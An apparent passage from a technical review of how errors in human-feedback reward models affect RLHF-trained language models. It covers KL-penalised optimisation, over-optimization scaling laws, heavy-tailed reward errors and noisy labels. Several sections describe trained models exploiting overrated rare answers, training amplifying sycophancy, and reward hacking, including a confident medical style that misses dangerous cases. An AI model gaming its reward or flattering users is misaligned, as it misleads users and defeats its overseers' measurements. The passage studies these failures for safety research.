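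Finding the exact point of indifference takes many questions. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimate the whole utility function from choices between gambles for money. They assume Gumbel noise, which again gives the logistic link, but they fix utility at 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best, so the data can determine the noise scale. They tested the method on a simulated investor. Real people are less consistent, and Chen and Liu cite evidence that they repeat the same risky choice only about 75% to 85% of the time.

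Utilities measured from gambles also reflect a person's attitude to risk. Suppose someone is indifferent between £40 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing. If nothing has a utility of 0 and £100 has a utility of 1, £40 has a utility of 0.5. This person may get half as much satisfaction from £40 as from £100, or they may dislike uncertainty. We can't tell which from the choice alone. Chen and Liu, like most economists, describe any utility curve with this shape as risk aversion.

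Whether this is a problem depends on what the developer wants. If a hospital is choosing how a model should answer one patient, the patient's caution about bad outcomes probably should count. A publisher that will keep only the best of thousands of poems has less reason to avoid an occasional failure, and would want to know the value of each poem apart from the annotator's dislike of risk. People may also misjudge small probabilities. To show that a medical error matters 10,000 times as much as a spelling mistake, an annotator would have to treat a 0.01% chance of the medical error as exactly as bad as a guaranteed spelling mistake.

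Attitudes to risk also affect the case for adding up different people's rewards. *The Sign Estimator* cites the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain conditions, a fair social choice must maximise the sum of individual utilities. The theorem concerns utilities inferred from choices between gambles, whereas reward models learn from choices between definite answers. Even an accurate reward model might therefore not measure the kind of utility that the theorem adds up.

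### What takes the place of the logistic link

All of these methods replace or supplement the assumption that choice rates reveal strength, and each needs an assumption of its own.

| Feedback | What it assumes about strength | Logistic formula still used? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated price | Value is proportional to money, and people report it honestly | No |
| Grades with fitted boundaries | Everyone uses the same boundaries | Yes |
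| Grades as population shares | Labels average out to the share of people who prefer an answer | Yes |
| Comparisons of improvements | People can tell which of two differences is larger | Yes, in training |
| Response times | Evidence builds up at a rate equal to the gap, with known reading time | Yes, as a consequence |
| Response times ranked within groups | Faster choices by the same person mean larger gaps | Yes, in a form for rankings |
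| Gambles | People weigh outcomes by their stated probabilities | Not at the point of indifference |

Developers could check these assumptions against each other by collecting two kinds of feedback on the same answers. If annotators would pay ten times as much for the medical improvement as for the better poem, they should be indifferent between a 10% chance of the medical improvement and the certainty of the better poem. A mismatch could arise because the money is imaginary, because of annotators' attitudes to risk, or because they misjudge probabilities, and further questions could separate these causes. If the two methods agreed across many prompts, that would be better evidence for the sizes of the gaps than either method could provide alone.

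## How errors in the reward scale reach the trained model

No kind of feedback gives a perfect reward scale, but whether an error changes what the trained model does depends on how developers use the rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the changes to a reward function that a given kind of data can't detect with the changes that a given use of the rewards can tolerate. If the use tolerates every undetectable change, the data are good enough for it. For example, comparisons between answers to one prompt can't detect a constant added to all of that prompt's rewards. The constant doesn't affect choosing among those answers, but it does affect finding out which prompts a model handles well.

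### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. If a distortion of the rewards preserves the order of the answers, the same answer is chosen, even if a reward gap of 20 shrinks to 5. Sun and colleagues call preserving this order "order consistency", and they are right that a reward model needs nothing more for best-of-n.

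They also prove that a model that reproduces annotators' choices closely enough will mostly rank answers by their true reward. But the theorem applies only if the model matches more than 85% of the recorded choices. If annotators pick the worse answer 30% of the time, even a perfect reward model will match only 70% of their choices, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry reward models with ordinary classifiers, which process one answer at a time. In more than 12,000 runs, they varied the language model, the dataset, the number of labels and the share of wrong labels, which ranged from 5% to 38%. Existing reward models replaced human annotators and supplied the true rewards. Each trained model then picked the answer it scored highest from 500 answers to each new prompt. The classifiers usually picked better answers, and the quality of their picks fell less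 as the share of wrong labels rose, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

The Bradley-Terry formula therefore isn't essential for best-of-n. It is unclear whether the classifiers' scores would also be good for training a policy, because training a policy for each run would have taken too much compute.

Sun and colleagues also got better reward models by training them on comparisons between answers to different prompts. Such answers tend to be further apart in reward, so a noisy judge makes fewer mistakes. The simulated annotators could easily compare them because they gave every text a score, but a person may not know whether a poem is better than an explanation of taxes.

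### What training under a KL penalty requires

Training a policy under a KL penalty depends on the sizes of the gaps as well. To see why, we can work out the best policy for a single prompt. The policy π should maximise

Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where π₀ is the starting policy and the sums run over all possible answers y. Now define another policy,

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

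where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives r(y) = β × ln( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β × ln Z. If we put that expression into the objective, it becomes

β × ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The choice of π doesn't affect the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

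Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies every weight by the same factor, which Z cancels, so the best policy stays the same. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number also leaves it the same if the developer multiplies β by that number. No other change does so for every possible starting policy. Developers normally use one β for all prompts, so doubling the rewards for medical questions alone would change the best policy.

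| Use of the rewards | Changes that do no harm |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Anything that keeps the order of the answers to each prompt |
| Training with a fixed β | Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt |
| Training with a fixed amount of KL divergence | Adding a constant for each prompt, and multiplying all rewards by one positive number |

Kallus also proves a limit on the damage from all other errors when the amount of divergence is fixed. Suppose we shift and rescale the learned rewards in these harmless ways until they are as close as possible to the true ones. If ρ is the typical size of the remaining error, the learned policy's probabilities differ from the best policy's by at most a constant times ρ. Kallus doesn't give the constant's value, and the proof assumes that every answer the starting model can write has at least some minimum probability. For long texts this minimum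 would be tiny, so the limit may be too loose to be useful.

Unlike these harmless changes, the compression caused by flipped labels distorts the policy. When slips reverse 10% of labels, a true reward gap of 3 between two answers becomes 1.83. If β is 1 and the answers start out equally likely, the policy will write the better one 86% of the time instead of 95%. Lowering β to 0.61 would restore the 95%. But where the true gap is 1, which the slips reduce to 0.78, the policy would then write the better answer 78% of the time instead of 73%.

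Those losses are fairly small, since the policy still favours the better answer. Compression does more damage when training weighs frequent small gains against a rare large loss. Suppose a model can answer medical questions in a confident style that skips the follow-up questions. Nine times in ten, this raises the reward by 1, but one time in ten the answer misses something dangerous and the reward is 20 lower. The confident style is worse on average, by 1.1. If the reward model has learned the loss of 20 as a loss of 5, the same style looks better by 0.4. Any learned loss smaller than 9 would make the confident style look better. If the rewards are learned from direct comparisons, random errors in 0.7% of labels would cap the learned loss at 5 while leaving the gain of 1 almost unchanged.

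If the policy could distinguish the dangerous cases, it could give confident answers in the other nine and a cautious one in the tenth, and a learned loss of 5 would be enough to produce this behaviour. The formula for π* assumes the policy can do this, because it sets the probabilities for each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt and often can't distinguish the exceptional patient in advance. The sizes of gaps therefore matter most when the policy has to respond the same way to cases it can't distinguish.

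### From a wrong model of people to wrong rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's rewards from their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when a wrong assumption about that behaviour is harmless. Their condition is that people behave exactly as the assumed model predicts for some harmlessly altered version of their true rewards.

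This condition holds when the noise scale is twice as large as developers assume for every question, since halving β corrects the mistake, but not when it is twice as large only for medical questions.

Skalse and Abate also identify every change to a reward function that keeps all possible policies in the same order. In a task with several steps, developers can multiply all rewards by a positive constant, or give a bonus for reaching a position and take it back when the agent leaves. They can also move reward between the chance outcomes of an action, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. For a single answer to a prompt, they can only multiply all rewards by the same positive constant and add a constant for each prompt. Ranking all policies correctly therefore takes as much information about rewards as training under a KL penalty.

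This standard is strict because it counts any harmful error as a failure, however small. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, instead ask how large the error in the rewards can get. They study demonstrations, such as someone steering a vehicle, and measure the error in the assumed model of people by its KL divergence from their real behaviour.

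Hong and colleagues first prove that any dataset could have come from a person who behaves almost exactly as assumed in every situation, but whose true reward parameters are very far from the inferred ones. The proof relies on a person whose behaviour departs from the assumed model only at the exact actions in the dataset. For example, a driver might be unusually likely to turn the wheel by 12.31 degrees but not by 12.30. They think this is unlikely to happen in practice.

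They get a more useful result by assuming that the log-probability of behaviour is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least c as the reward parameters change. Then

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

Halving the error in the model of people halves this limit. For a pairwise choice with a logistic link, the curvature c is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the choice. It is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.01 when p is 99%, so 2/c rises from 8 to about 200. Nearly certain choices therefore leave the most room for error, and a wrong link or a few flipped labels also distort them most.

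Hong and colleagues tested simulated biases and real human demonstrations in simple grids and a lunar landing game. Small errors in the model of human behavior led to only small errors in the inferred rewards. They didn't try to put a bound on the resulting loss in the policy's performance, because a new environment can magnify even a slight error in the rewards.

### Rare answers with large errors

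Rewards can be very accurate on average and still produce a very bad policy. Suppose every answer to a prompt is worth 0, except for one kind that is worth −5. The starting model writes this bad kind once in 10,000 attempts. The reward model scores every other answer correctly but gives the bad kind 12. Its root-mean-square error is 0.17, and almost no randomly chosen pair of answers would reveal the mistake. With β at 1, the best policy for these rewards writes the bad kind 94% of the time, because exp(12), about 163,000, more than offsets the 1-in-10,000 starting probability.

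Raising β to 2 cuts that figure to 4%, so a stronger KL penalty can offer a lot of protection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether some penalty will always be strong enough depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If the starting model writes an answer with a small probability q, a policy that writes it a fraction α of the time has a KL divergence of roughly

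α × ln( α / q )

Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, with errors of at least x occurring with probability 1/x² in the starting model's answers. Errors of at least 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. A policy that writes such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 in average reward for a divergence of less than 0.1. Errors of at least a million occur once in a trillion answers, and a policy can gain the same 10 by writing such answers once in 100,000 attempts, for a divergence of about 0.0002. However large β is, the policy can therefore get enormous rewards with no real improvement, while almost always answering as the starting model would.

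Normally distributed errors don't allow this because they become rare much faster as they get larger. An error of six standard deviations occurs about once in a billion answers. A model that produced such an answer 1% of the time would raise its average error by only 0.06 standard deviations, at a divergence of 0.16. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true utility, weakening the penalty can raise true utility without limit, provided utility has no upper limit. They concede that errors and utility are probably related in practice.

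They then examined two open reward models. One gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. They also searched for strings of text that this reward model would overrate. The best string they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would have meant a divergence of 13 for a gain in reward of about 0.02. These results are reassuring, but they describe the rewards, not the errors, which nobody can measure without knowing the true utilities. Newer reward models could also behave differently.

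Capping high rewards would rule out the worst case, because an answer the model rarely writes could no longer score high enough to raise the average reward much. Only rewards that are far too high cause this problem, so developers could leave very low rewards uncapped. Capping those too would hide the difference between a reward of −5 and a reward of −20.

### How performance rises and then falls

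Over-optimization is what happens when further training raises the learned reward but lowers the true one. The classic experiments are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human judgment and labelled the data for other reward models, known as proxies. As a policy trained on a proxy moved away from its starting point, its gold score first rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score followed the formula

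d × (a − b × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. The score peaks when ln d is a/b − 1 and returns to its starting level when ln d is a/b. Whatever the values of a and b, all the improvement is gone once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised a policy's proxy score but did not measurably change its gold score. Stopping training earlier would apparently have worked about as well in this experiment. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones but over-optimized by about the same amount.

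DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model, but they can still over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a policy can safely move when the proxy has learned from M comparisons. In their theoretical model, the average improvement over the starting policy is at most

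σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2 × p × M) ) )

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit. More data does raise it, but very slowly.

In one test, a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters judged up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and much smaller proxies were trained on its choices. Each proxy then picked the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192. The highest gold score each proxy could reach rose in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of judged pairs. √(ln M) increases by only 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000.

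The pattern persisted when Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy enough that 33.6% of them were wrong. But similar curves can have different scores, so we can't infer from this how much the noise reduced the improvement. The simulated judge also made most of its mistakes on close pairs, where choosing the wrong answer matters least. The researchers only selected or reweighted answers from the starting model, so they haven't yet tested the formula by training a policy.

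### How a slight bias grows

Training can amplify even a small systematic error that annotators share. Suppose two answers are equally good but one flatters the user, and annotators choose that one 55% of the time. With s at 1, the fitted reward gap is 0.2. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the optimal policy also gives the flattering answer 55% of the time. That rises to 88% with β at 0.1 and 98% with β at 0.05.

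Shapira and colleagues use this mechanism to explain how RLHF can make a model more sycophantic. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's answers that agree with the user, and m₀ the average over those that correct the mistake. Then

new odds of agreeing = old odds × m₁ / m₀

Training makes the model more sycophantic on a prompt exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If β is large, this depends on whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward. If β is small, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average.

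For example, suppose agreeing and correcting answers are equally common at first. Every correcting answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other 1% have a reward of 6. Agreeing answers have a much lower average reward, and their share falls from 50% to 43% when β is 3. But when β is 1, it rises to 65%. A developer who tried gentle training first (β = 3) could therefore conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy, then get the opposite result by training harder (β = 1).

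To test how often reward models favor agreeing with the user over correcting them, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

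These averages also predicted the effect of best-of-n. Picking from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the average favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. The experiment supports the account of how training amplifies a bias, but it doesn't establish that annotators caused the bias, because it started from finished reward models.

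By the same formula, subtracting β × ln(m₁ / m₀) from the reward of every agreeing answer brings the odds back to where they started. In the example with β at 1, this penalty would be about 0.61. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that don't increase agreement, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the policy RLHF would otherwise have produced. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too.

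### What happens to the policy when labels get worse

Noisy labels can look fairly harmless when only the reward model is tested. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced varying shares of their graded labels with random ones. With 25% random labels, the reward model still scored 80.4% on RewardBench, close to its score without added noise. It scored 75.7% with 50% random labels and 53.2% with 100%.

A policy can get worse even when such a score doesn't. Chittepu and colleagues added errors to the labels for their method of comparing preferences. As the errors increased, the policies won fewer comparisons and their reward gaps matched the AI scores less closely. Accuracy on new pairs fell only slightly for one version of the method and rose slightly for the other, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the decline.

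In other tasks, policies have performed adequately despite many wrong labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that in tests on simulated four-legged robots, every preference-based method performed worse as the share of wrong labels approached 50%, the point at which labels contain no information about which behaviour is better.

The same paper reports that people's choices between clips of a simulated hand holding a pen contradicted the task's official reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. It attributes this to noise, but random mistakes alone can't raise the rate above 50%. The annotators may have been judging something else, such as how promising the hand's position looked at the end of a clip. If so, concentrating harder wouldn't have made their choices match the official reward.

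Errors are harder to tolerate when training uses each label directly. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models earned rewards for matching recorded answers, some of which were wrong. Performance was measurably worse with as little as 20% to 30% noise. With 50% noise, all the improved training algorithms in the study scored 3.1 to 7.3 percentage points below standard training on clean data. The models also wrote shorter reasoning as noise increased. On AIME, a difficult mathematics test, the average length fell from 1,343 tokens with clean data to 932 when all the data were noisy.

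The difference may arise because a reward model learns from many similar comparisons, so correct labels can outweigh a wrong one. A wrong answer key, by contrast, gives the wrong reward every time the model being trained attempts that question. The tasks and models also differ, so these studies don't isolate the cause.

### Errors that do little harm

Many errors in individual rewards have little effect because training hardly uses them. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. In their simplest case, without a KL penalty, each answer has a score that determines its probability, and training changes this score at a rate of

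π(y) × ( r(y) − average reward )

If an answer should get a reward of −3 but gets −1, and the policy's average reward is 2, training lowers the answer's probability either way. An error also matters little if π(y), the probability that the policy writes the answer, is close to zero.

This second result is consistent with the earlier example, in which a bad answer comes to dominate from a starting probability of 1 in 10,000, because that example concerned the best policy for the learned rewards, which training approaches only gradually. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on rare answers stay harmless for a limited time. The longer training lasts, the rarer the answers must be for this guarantee to hold. This fits the over-optimization experiments, in which training on a flawed reward model first improves the policy and later damages it.

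Some reward errors can help training reach the best answer sooner. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1, and the model initially gives the mediocre answer much more often than the best one. Training first makes the mediocre answer dominant, and can then take a very long time to replace it with the best one. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training makes the best answer dominant without this delay.

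Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, but it learned both when rewarded only for following both. With some other pairs of instructions, half credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed, so developers can't rely on withholding partial credit.

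These effects may help explain why standard tests are poor predictors of how well a reward model will train a policy. Shang and colleagues used 13 reward models to train each of four language models, with another reward model supplying the true rewards. They then tried to predict each policy's improvement from how accurately its reward model ranked answers, and from a revised accuracy measure that ignores a mistake if the overrated answer still scores below the policy's average. The revised measure usually predicted better, but even its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

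Ranking accuracy doesn't measure the reward scale, so a weak correlation with it doesn't show that errors in the scale are harmless. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still lead to slow training if the policy's likely answers all get nearly the same reward. Shrinking all the rewards by the same factor can therefore slow training, even though a smaller β would cancel the change in the formula for the best policy. Because different policies write different answers, the same reward model can also suit one policy and not another.

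The errors that do serious damage may also be few enough to repair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a flawed reward function written by hand, such as one that rewards high average speed in traffic and can teach cars to block highway on-ramps. The method trains a policy on these rewards, has judges compare its behaviour with a reference policy's, and learns a correction to add to the original rewards. When the original rewards rank a pair of behaviours wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse one and leaving the reward of the better one unchanged.

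In tests with simulated judges on several tasks known for producing such failures, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives, including learning a whole reward function from comparisons, and needed far fewer comparisons. Comparing the trained policy's behaviour helps because it directs the judges' attention to the errors that the policy has found and exploited. A random sample of behaviour from before training might not contain any of them.
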